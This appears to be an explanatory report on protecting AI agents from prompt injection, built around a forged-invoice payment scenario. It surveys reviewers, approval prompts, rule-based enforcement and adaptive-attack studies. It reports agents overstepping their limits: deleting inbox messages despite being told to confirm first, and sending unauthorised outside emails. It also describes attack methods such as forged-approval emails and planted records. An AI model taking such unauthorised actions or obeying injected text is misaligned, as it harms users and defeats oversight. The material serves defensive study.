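An isolated reviewer of the bookkeeping assistant would receive only the owner's request to pay this month's invoices and a proposed payment of £4,000 to Harlow Paper. The payment fits the request, but without the emails or the supplier register, the reviewer can't determine whether the account number came from a genuine letter, a forged invoice or the assistant's own mistake. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation with the example of an agent that cancels a job by its number when the user never specified that job. The classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

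If the reviewer reads the emails, it may find Harlow Paper's real announcement, but it may also find a forged one and believe it. Withholding much of the context is the best way to protect the reviewer, but this limits its ability to weigh context, which is the best reason to use a second model.

More context doesn't always improve the decision, though. Anthropic's classifier did worse on the overeager cases when it was given the agent's messages and the tool results. When it was given neither those nor the user's messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

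A developer can also give the reviewer facts collected by ordinary software. Auto mode's classifier now receives information about whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode on synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic added this sort of context and made other improvements. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

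Wu and colleagues take the idea further in a system called Caper. It works as follows:

1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment and cuts off the network.
2. It runs the command and records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to connect.
3. A second model reads a short report of these effects along with the user's task, and decides.
4. If the model refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

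Caper was tested on tasks where a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper, and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of those. Auto mode was one of the six systems, but it used another company's model as its classifier, so the comparison doesn't measure Anthropic's product.

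Caper's reviewer also reads parts of earlier tool outputs, so an attacker's text can still reach it. The method also works only for effects that Caper can undo, and a bank transfer can't be tried out and then rolled back. For the false payment, the closest equivalent is software that shows the reviewer that the account on file for Harlow Paper ends in 0442. The reviewer would then have the same fact as the five-line rule, but could ask for more evidence instead of refusing.

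Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He is still unsure how any reviewer could stop an attack with hidden effects, such as one in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package as routine setup.

### What people do with approval prompts

An approval prompt pauses the agent, shows a person the proposed action and waits for a click. A person has advantages as a judge, but only if they stop to think. The owner may remember that Harlow Paper's director mentioned a new bank, and can phone to check, whatever an email says.

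Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

A study using Anthropic's 1,053 planted commands measured attention more directly. A research vendor hired testers for a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so asking them as well would have raised the total to 89.6%.

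The testers weren't working on their own code, which gave them less reason to be careful, and Anthropic had a product to promote. But Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users largely choose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap.

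People did better in a smaller study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's published differences imply that people who approved each action let through about 40% of those seven, and an automated reviewer about 46%. The participants had just practised on examples and saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, whereas a developer in a long coding session may see hundreds of raw commands.

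Yan's third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worst, letting through about 60% of unrequested actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions one at a time, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

Permission prompts are also often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with coding agents and found that 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that didn't tell the user enough. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the script contains.

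*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, so experienced users' approvals don't necessarily show growing trust. Users also set up their tools to show them fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

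Sandboxing reduces the number of permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. In an illustrative sample from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720, and only three stopped for the user.

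Fewer prompts should help, because the testers' attention fell during their sessions, but even fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands. Sandboxes also suit coding better than bookkeeping. A coding agent can do most of its work on local files, but a bookkeeping agent has to reach outside the sandbox to make a payment.

### What makes a confirmation valid

Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox. A confirmation protects the user only if the application holds the action until the confirmation arrives. It should also meet three further conditions.

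First, the prompt has to show the exact action, and the application must then carry out that action and no other. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. It also points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. A useful prompt for the false payment would therefore include the account on file:

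```
Pay £4,000 to Harlow Paper
Account ending 7731 (account on file ends 0442)
Approve in your banking app before 14:10
```

Ordinary software has to write this text from the tool call and the register. If the assistant wrote it, a manipulated assistant could leave out the second line.

Second, the confirmation has to expire. Otherwise, an attacker could reuse the owner's approval for a second payment, or save it until circumstances changed. OpenAI's override for Auto-review comes close. A user can approve one refused action for one retry in the same context. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions, and the reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again. By contrast, one click on a "don't ask again" button approves future actions that the user hasn't seen.

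Third, the confirmation needs something the agent can't produce. Valente and Zalewski's system can require a touch on a physical security key, a selfie or a manager's approval. It can also require a written justification, but that is much weaker against a manipulated agent, since a language model can write one in seconds. A touch proves only that somebody was there, so the system should tie it to the payment shown on the screen.

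Chrome meets these conditions unevenly. It requires the user's confirmation before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks. The model also has no direct access to saved passwords. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" and ask for permission or let the user complete the step.

### Choosing when to ask

If people stop reading approval prompts after seeing dozens of them, a designer has to choose carefully which actions need one. Meta's Rule of Two builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: seeing private data, reading untrusted content, and sending information out. Willison advises removing one of the three, and he thinks the last is usually the easiest to restrict.

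The false payment doesn't quite fit the trifecta, because the attacker steals money and needs no private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, uses broader categories:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent may have any two of these in one session and work unsupervised. If it needs all three, Meta requires supervision, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The bookkeeping assistant needs supervision because it reads strangers' emails, uses the firm's accounts and makes payments.

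Meta's options for an email assistant also apply to the invoices. The firm could remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, but an attacker who took over a supplier's mailbox would get past that. Removing B would cut the assistant off from the accounts and make it useless. Meta limits C by letting an agent send messages only to trusted recipients, or to others once a person has checked the draft. The firm could likewise let the assistant pay registered accounts up to the limit and ask the owner about the rest. The owner would see few prompts in most months, but would be asked about a new account for Harlow Paper.

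Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if a user approves an action without checking it. Meta also acknowledges that some useful agents run in the background, where asking a user for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. For those agents, it hopes that other models overseeing the agent will eventually give approval in place of a person.

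## Whether outside enforcement contains a manipulated agent

Two firms could send their bookkeeping assistants the same hundred malicious emails and both report an attack success rate of 0%, yet learn different things. If the first firm's assistant ignored every email, its payment rule was never tested, so the firm learned nothing about whether the rule works. If the second firm's assistant proposed 60 payments to the attacker's account and the payment rule blocked them all, that firm learned that its model is easy to fool.

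Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, names the two events that a single rate combines. Compromise means that the agent picks an action outside the user's task, and consequence means that the action takes effect. For a request q, a task t and a policy p:

compromise(q, t) = 1 if t does not authorize q, and 0 otherwise

harm(q, p, t) = compromise(q, t) × (1 if q runs under p, and 0 otherwise)

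The policy appears only in the second line. Over many attacks, the two factors in that line become the ones in the earlier formula for harm. To find out whether outside enforcement works, a tester has to separately measure the second factor, which is how often the check fails.

### One request under four kinds of credential

That is awkward to do because a language model may act differently each time it runs. If a tester runs an agent once with a broad credential and once with a narrow one, the agent may try to delete a file in the first run and only read it in the second. The narrow credential then looks effective, although it had nothing to refuse. Hagverdiyev avoids this with a method called paired replay:

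1. The agent receives a task, such as summarizing a report, and fetches some content that includes an injected instruction.
2. The agent proposes its next action. The test software freezes that request, including its arguments.
3. The software submits the identical request under four authorization conditions, and restores the files, calendar or accounts to the same state before each one.
4. If a condition refuses the request, the agent sees the refusal and gets one chance to do something else.

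In one condition, the agent has a valid credential with no limit on actions or resources. The other three restrict the agent to the actions and resources the task needs. They differ in whether the credential alone carries the restriction, whether the sender must also prove that it holds a secret key, and whether Open Policy Agent, a separate policy engine, decides what is allowed.

Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios, divided equally between files, calendars, mail and payments, and ran each one ten times on five small models. The last column of the table gives the results for the plain narrow credential. The other two narrow conditions gave nearly the same results.

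| Model | Requests outside the task | Ran with the broad credential | Ran with a narrow credential | Safe next step after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 of 1,280 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 of 1,280 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 of 1,267 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 154 of 1,277 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 | 54% |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 of 1,270 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 | 100% |

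The five models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. With the broad credential, 1,649 of them ran and the other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to authorization. An ordinary test of a narrow credential could easily have counted those 405 as successes for the defence. The narrow conditions refused all 2,054 requests and none of the 2,463 tool requests that the tasks permitted.

Hagverdiyev points out that the zeros are expected, because a working list of permitted actions refuses whatever isn't on it. The secret key and the policy engine made no difference here, since they protect against other problems, such as a stolen credential. The more useful finding is that after a refusal, most models either took a permitted action or stopped calling tools. This measure is generous, because the experiment didn't score the final answer, so an agent that gave up on the task would also count as continuing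 safely.

The experiment favoured the rules because Hagverdiyev wrote the permitted actions and resources for each scenario by hand, so they fitted the tasks exactly. A firm would have to find its own source of rules. The models were also much weaker than those in commercial agents, and a trial with larger hosted models produced no manipulated requests to replay. The check covered only the action and the resource. If a rule lets the bookkeeping assistant make payments from the firm's account and treats the payee's account number only as an argument, it allows the false payment to the account ending in 7731. In an early pilot, the narrow credential also allowed an agent to pay a legitimate bill twice.

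### Tests that assume the worst about the model

A tester can also skip persuading the agent and issue the attacker's tool call as if the agent had made it. The result then doesn't depend on how easily the model is manipulated, which matters because models change every few months. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) used this method with AgentDojo, a benchmark of mock office, travel, banking and Slack tools.

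AgentDojo pairs each user task with each attacker goal for the same application. Most studies use 629 pairs, while Muruaga's version has 949. After each run, the benchmark's code inspects the mock application, for example to see whether money has moved. It scores the attacker's goal and the user's task separately, which gives an attack success rate and a measure of utility.

Muruaga designed and tested a system that compares each tool call with a task declared at the start of the session and forbids certain combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the exact call that would achieve the attacker's goal. This was possible for only 609 pairs, because some goals don't require a tool call.

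The system reduced the success rate of inserted calls that sent data or money out to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the application. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for deletions, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for changes to records, such as calendar entries and scheduled payments. Overall, 18 of the 609 attacks (3.0%) succeeded with the system in place.

In 14 of the 18, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. Twelve of those created a calendar event during a task that also involved writing something, and two changed a scheduled payment. The system sorts tools into broad types such as "read" and "write", so it could not distinguish the attacker's calendar event from the user's. The remaining four were able to delete files because Muruaga had not listed reading followed by deleting as a forbidden combination.

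Muruaga doesn't consider either problem a core limitation. Adding the missing combination takes only one line, but somebody has to think of it first. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, removing a single combination from the list raised successful data thefts from 0% to 39.9%. The overlap with the user's task seems more serious, because it also occurs with the false invoice payment, where the attacker wants a payment during a task that consists of making payments. Among the InjecAgent attacks that do direct harm without stealing data, 60.4% still succeeded with the full list in place. These needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take.

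The protection also reduced how many user tasks the agent completed. Across the 949 pairs, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve. The drop was largest for banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured both factors with models that were actually manipulated. They gave two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, tasks using email, file, database and industrial equipment tools. Behind the strictest of four outside checks, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of attacks, and the call took effect in 1.3% of attacks. For the larger model, the figures were 84% and 7.7%. A manipulated agent therefore got its harmful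 action past the check about 2% of the time with the smaller model and 9% with the larger. The 5% in the earlier illustration was invented, but it is a reasonable guess for this kind of check.

In the same experiment, the researchers also tested defences around the model. When they marked untrusted text and added a second model to detect injections, the share of attacks that the agents obeyed fell to 12% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger. With the larger model, these defences did better than the outside check, though the attacks never changed.

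### How Progent and CaMeL perform

Progent, which checks a tool call's name and arguments, and CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, are the two rule-based systems that other researchers have tested most often. In its developers' tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. CaMeL's developers report that, on the same benchmark, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded.

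Tests by other researchers gave more mixed results. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested both systems, and their own system of the same name, against AgentDojo's standard attack. The table's Qwen2.5-7B rows come from *Adaptive Evaluation*, and the others come from Hempel and colleagues. "Tasks completed" means user tasks the agent finished while under attack.

| Defence | Agent's model | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
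|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| None | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 59.8% |
| Progent | GPT-4.1 | 11.5% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 0.2% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | GPT-4.1 | 2.7% | 69.5% |
| None | Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 72.0% |
| Progent | Qwen3.6-35B | 5.4% | 70.2% |
| CaMeL | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.4% | 37.0% |
| KAIROS | Qwen3.6-35B | 1.3% | 76.5% |

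Both systems stopped most attacks in every test. CaMeL stopped nearly all of them, but with GPT-4.1 it completed far fewer tasks than its developers report. This is probably partly because Hempel and colleagues ran every defence without a person to approve blocked actions, and CaMeL relies on that approval for some tasks. They also used a different model, ran each configuration only once, and were promoting a rival system.

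Progent's attack success rate ranges from 1.0% to 11.5%, most likely because the tests used different policies. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes two ways to have a language model write Progent's rules. In one, GPT-4o writes the rules for an agent that runs on the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, and the rules can't change during the task. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter model writes a fixed list of allowed tools. When Muruaga ran Progent with rules written by hand, no attacks succeeded, and Progent's developers report the same. Progent's enforcement therefore seems reliable, and the attacks in other tests probably succeeded because the automatically written rules allowed them.

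When its rules can't settle an action, KAIROS instead carries it out provisionally on a copy that nobody else can see. The agent continues, and a second model later approves or discards the action. Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version that refused these actions. The attack success rate hardly changed, but with no attack present the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks, compared with 85.1% for the full system. In this test, the fixed rules provided the security, and the second model let the agent complete tasks that the strict version blocked. The rules settled 83% of legitimate actions without the second model.

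KAIROS also helped agents under attack finish more tasks than with no defence. An undefended agent that follows an injection often abandons the user's request, whereas KAIROS tells the agent that its action didn't go ahead and that the rest of the request still applies.

A defense that lowers the attack success rate is of little use if the agent can no longer do its job. AgentDyn is a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent can't know at the start which actions it will need. In its published results, which Hempel and colleagues reproduce, Progent cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed with no attacker present also fell, from 53.3% to 6.7%. KAIROS also had a 1.7% attack success rate, and it completed 51.7% of the tasks.

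Tests on other benchmarks gave similar results. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, built a guard that checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy justifies each action, and tested it on 91 attacks that arrive through add-on skills and helper files. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the guard cut the attack success rate from 36.3% to 5.5%. On another benchmark, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 76% of its harmless tasks with this guard, compared with 52% and 42% with two older defences. Putting the same policy in the model's instructions without enforcing it in code helped only modestly.

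### What a fixed set of attacks can't establish

Nearly all of these figures come from attacks written before the defence existed. Filters and model training also looked strong against such attacks until Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each defence. *Adaptive Evaluation* argues that confidence in outside enforcement is premature because it rests on the same method of testing.

One weakness of a fixed set is that attacks may fail because of the model rather than the defence. In that paper's test, every attack on the office tools failed even without a defence. Its authors checked a sample run and found that the agent had read the injected text and simply answered the user's question. Results from those tasks are therefore not evidence that Progent works. Better models create the same problem. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only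 0.3% of the time, so almost any defence added to that model would look excellent.

A fixed set can also hide careless programming. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 harmful tool calls, many with unusually formatted arguments meant to get past a check. A simple list of allowed tools let 27 through, a basic check on the arguments let through 18, a more careful version of that check 6, and the strictest check, which tied each permission to the task, 1.

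The researchers then used simulated agents to compare the basic and careful versions. Against an attacker who made one attempt without varying the arguments, both versions allowed 15% of attacks, so they would have scored the same on a fixed benchmark. Against an attacker who varied the arguments over as many as 25 attempts, the basic version failed 85% of the time and the careful version 31%. The researchers had to assume how often the simulated agent obeys an injection, but the checks were real code.

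The most important gap in testing with AgentDojo is that its attacker goals don't change to suit the defence. Rewording an injection can get it past a filter but not past the five-line payment rule, so an attacker who knows the rule would ask for something harmful that it permits, such as a payment to a registered supplier for goods that never arrived. The test can't show how often such an attack would work.

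### Attackers who adapt to the check

A few researchers have tested defences against attacks adapted to them. *Adaptive Evaluation* includes an early and fairly weak test of this kind on Progent. The researchers aimed their injection at the language model that updates Progent's rules, presenting the harmful action as a routine step with prior approval. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. Progent's developers had tried similar attacks and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

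The researchers suspect that the gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey, which would make their attack a poor one, so they don't treat this as proof that Progent is hard to beat. Attack success fell from 10.8% to 4.2% on Slack tasks but rose from 1.9% to 3.7% on banking tasks, although the rise was small enough to be noise. They used one weak model and eight user tasks per application, repeated three times. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. Progent also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model, and the share of tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, which might be a more pressing problem for a firm than the remaining attacks.

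Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated the attacker and ran it against ten defences. It works in a loop:

1. A language model receives a list of earlier injections and how many user tasks each one hijacked.
2. It works out why some did better than others and what sort of defence might be present.
3. It writes a new injection, which the software tries on the defended agent.
4. The score goes back on the list, and after six rounds the software keeps the best new injection.

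This attacker knows only whether its attempts succeed, as an outsider watching a bank account would. That was enough to defeat some filters, such as PIGuard, which stopped every standard attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini but let 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeed. With the same agent, attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time with Progent, which did no worse against the adaptive attacker than against the standard attack. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the agent's useful work more than any other defence did.

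Ma and colleagues also grouped the user tasks by how much they left to outside text. "Change my address to..." leaves nothing open. "Pay the bill in this file" specifies the action but takes the amount and recipient from the file, much like the owner's request to pay this month's invoices. "Do everything on my to-do list" leaves even the action open. With no defence, standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time for the most open requests, and 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds.

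Progent and DRIFT, another system that limits the agent to a plan, kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of request, but for many of the most open-ended requests they did so by allowing only read-only tools. With only those tools, the agent can't make any payment, whether to a stranger who tries to trick it or for a bill on the to-do list.

When adaptive attacks made progress against outside enforcement, they usually did so through a language model that takes part in the decision. DRIFT uses a model to judge instructions while the agent works, and the adaptive attacker raised the attack success rate against it from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS with the same attacker, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded. In the successful attacks, the user had told the agent to follow a document, and KAIROS's second model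 mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) compares two ways of setting an agent's policy within a single system, CoDA. No adaptive attack succeeded when the policy was fixed before the agent read any untrusted text. When a language model selected the policy, adaptive attacks breached about 10% of the banking scenarios but none in the other three applications.

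This is fairly good evidence that clever wording doesn't get an injection past a fixed rule. It is much weaker evidence that a determined attacker can't get past one, because AutoDojo's loop improves the injection's text but never changes the attacker's goal. Its attacker also doesn't know which defence it faces and gets only six rounds. In a harder test, the attacker would read the policy and could choose any harmful action the policy allows. *Adaptive Evaluation* names this test as the next experiment.

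Muruaga tested the system against 24 attack variants, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of it. The system blocked 23. The other attack read the data in one session and sent it out in another, which worked because the system keeps no record of earlier actions after a session ends. Muruaga designed both the attacks and the defence, so someone else might have found more gaps.

Aljumaily and colleagues used their simulation to estimate what a fully compromised agent could do if it tried every attack in their set. With only a filter or a warning in the prompt, it always achieved the most severe kind of harm. With the strictest outside check, it took an unauthorized action in 23% of episodes but never a severe one. For example, it could put a false statement in a report it was allowed to write or add a malicious link to a permitted email. But the researchers rated severity by the tool used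 rather than the content, so a false entry in a supplier register would count as minor even if it led to a large payment.

They also simulated a person approving the agent's actions with no outside check in place. Even a reviewer who caught 90% of harmful requests and never got tired let a severe action through in 92.6% of episodes, because the agent could keep asking. Adding a fixed limit on the number of requests, after which the software refuses automatically, bounded the damage. The simulated reviewer is an assumption, not a measurement of real people, but repeated attempts make at least one wrong approval more likely with any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a refused request.

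## Whether rules can tell a legitimate action from a manipulated one

The five-line payment policy refuses to pay Harlow Paper at a new account, even if the supplier really has changed banks. Suppose the only notice of a change is an email giving an account ending in 7731. A criminal could send the same email. If the owner loosens the rule to accept any new account sent from Harlow Paper's email address, the firm can pay its supplier again, but it will also pay anyone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox.

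This is an ordinary fraud that predates AI agents. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales on criminals who combine a supplier's compromised correspondence with altered payment instructions. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) classes this fraud as a kind of business email compromise, which, according to the FBI's 2024 reporting, still costs victims billions of dollars.

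### What makes an action appropriate

The false notice doesn't have to contain an instruction. It can state that Harlow Paper has a new account, and what matters is whether that is true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that separating instructions from data therefore can't solve the whole problem. They turn instead to contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

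A norm in this theory has five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend from sharing information to taking actions. For the payment to Harlow Paper, they would be:

- **Sender:** whoever is really asking for the payment, either Harlow Paper or somebody using its name.
- **Receiver:** whoever holds the account ending in 7731.
- **Subject:** those whose data or interests are at stake, here the firm and its supplier.
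- **Information type:** the action itself, a £4,000 payment to a new account.
- **Transmission principle:** the authority for the action, here the owner's request to pay what the firm owes.

An attacker supplies a false value for one of the five parameters of contextual integrity. A forged email gives a false sender, and a claim that the owner has already approved the change gives a false transmission principle. A judge who gets all five right must still decide whether the action serves the people it affects, and an attacker can lie about that too, for instance by claiming that an important client will leave unless the assistant replies today.

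The five-line policy checks the receiver's account but leaves out the sender altogether, so it can't recognize a genuine change.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that some cases have no good answer. Harlow Paper may have changed banks and written the email, or an attacker may have written the same email from Harlow Paper's mailbox. Everything the judge can see is identical in both cases, including the register, the earlier correspondence and the result of every check so far.

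Let p be the probability that the judge pays on this evidence. Because the evidence is the same, p has to be the same in both worlds:

chance of paying the attacker = p

chance of refusing the real supplier = 1 − p

The two chances always add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. A judge that always gives the same answer to the same evidence, such as a fixed rule, is certain to be wrong in one of the two worlds.

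The proof applies to any judge, whether it is a rule, the agent, a second model or a person. This weakens the best argument for relying on the agent's judgement, which is that the agent has more context than anyone else. Extra context helps only if something in it would differ between the two worlds. For example, two years of genuine correspondence don't help if the attacker has read it all and can refer to it.

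Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their result is conditional. They don't prove that such a pair of worlds exists in every deployment, and a trusted check that gives different results in the two worlds removes the problem. They expect these cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because attackers can invent any number of plausible situations and each verification method covers only some of them. That seems likely, but it is a prediction, and the "always" in their title is stronger than what they prove.

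### What each error costs

The proof treats the two errors alike, but their costs can be very different. Let f be the share of these emails that are forged, L the loss from paying a forged one, and D the cost of delaying a genuine payment. The expected cost per email is

p × f × L + (1 − p) × (1 − f) × D

Suppose that 10 of every 100 emails announcing a new account are forged, that acting on a forged one loses £4,000, and that delaying a genuine payment costs £50 in late fees and apologies. Suppose also that phoning the supplier to check costs £5 of someone's time, and that the call confirms every genuine change but misses one forgery in 50.

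| What the firm does with 100 emails | Forgeries it pays | Genuine payments it delays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays every time | 10 | 0 | £40,000 |
| Pays half of them at random | 5 | 45 | £22,250 |
| Refuses every time | 0 | 90 | £4,500 |
| Phones the supplier first | 0.2 on average | 0 | £1,300 |

Without the phone call, refusing costs less than paying when f, the share of requests that are forged, is above D ÷ (L + D), which is about 1.2% here. A blunt rule that rejects every new account is sensible for this firm, even though nine in ten of the requests it rejects are legitimate. If a late payment stopped a delivery and cost £2,000, the threshold would rise to 33% and the firm would do better to pay every time. But f wouldn't stay at 10%, because criminals would send more forgeries to a firm that always paid.

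The call helps because Harlow Paper will confirm the change if it is real and deny it if it isn't. The caller has to use a number the firm already had, since an attacker could put a false one in the email. Once the owner has entered the confirmed account in the register, the five-line policy works again without changes.

*ClawSafety* (2026) illustrates why an attacker must not be able to edit the second source, and why one protected source is more useful than several editable ones. In one of its tests, an agent compared the details in an email with five other local sources, found that all five disagreed with it, and flagged the email as likely fraud. But the agent accepted a false bank routing number after the testers had planted the number in several of the records it consulted.

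### Forged approval

Attackers can also forge the user's permission. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. One version included a claim that the recipient's assistant already had permission to act, while the other had a neutral clause instead, such as a remark that an automated reply would be fine.

Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds of email apart. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The emails contained none of the usual injection phrases, and the detectors' input didn't include the user's request, which determines whether an email's claim is false. Any detector given only the email would have the same difficulty.

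The next experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an email assistant. Its user had asked only for a summary or something similar, so it should not have sent anything. The original emails caused it to send a message 0.67% of the time. An attacking model then rewrote the emails after each failure, with up to 15 attempts in each of three runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common method was to include what looked like an earlier message from the user. In one example, the assistant had correctly attributed the original claim to a third party, but it attributed the rewritten version to the user. Without further changes, the best emails also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

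The conditions favoured the attacker, who could read the assistant's standing instructions. Those instructions also told the assistant to act without asking the user whenever it judged an action appropriate. Even so, the jump from under 1% to 96.7% is strong evidence that an agent can't reliably judge from text alone whether an approval is genuine.

A program that withheld the sending tool during summary tasks would have stopped every one of these messages, so this isn't evidence against fixed rules. Software can also record approvals in a place the agent can't write to. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. A defence that cuts the agent off from everything in the email would ignore the approval even if it were real. A rule could instead require an approval in the expenses system, where only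 the head of department can enter one.

### Permission that spreads to other requests

Agents can also exceed their permission without any forgery. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague forwards an outside email and asks for an internal job that the user has authorized, such as creating a ticket, and a message to the outside contact, which the user has not authorized. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34, and GPT-5.2 in 65.

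When the user added that external communication needed their approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to 12% for GPT-5.2. Much of the original failure therefore came from the user not stating this boundary. Once it is stated, a program can enforce it by checking whether the recipient's address is on the company's domain, which would also stop the messages that GPT-5.2 still sent.

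Boundaries are harder to state in advance when a user gives a broad instruction such as "handle my project emails". In another test, a user gave an agent a general job and a colleague then asked for something outside it. Three models complied 30% to 36% of the time. After the models had seen one to ten earlier requests within the job, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to about 24% for the other two. This supports the view that context improves an agent's judgement, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who can influence the early requests could mislead the agent about its job.

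They propose layers instead of letting agents approve their own actions. The model reasons about the context, and a separate system verifies claims against the facts. They also want developers to train models on pairs of situations that look alike but differ in what the user has delegated. For Harlow Paper, the model would notice the change announced in the email and find the order behind the invoice. The separate system would hold the payment until someone had confirmed the account.

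### Requests that leave the decision to a document

A rule is easiest to write when the user's request specifies the action. "Pay Harlow Paper £4,000 at the account ending in 0442" includes all the details a program needs to check the payment. If the request is "Pay this month's invoices", the agent has to get the suppliers, amounts and accounts from documents that other people wrote.

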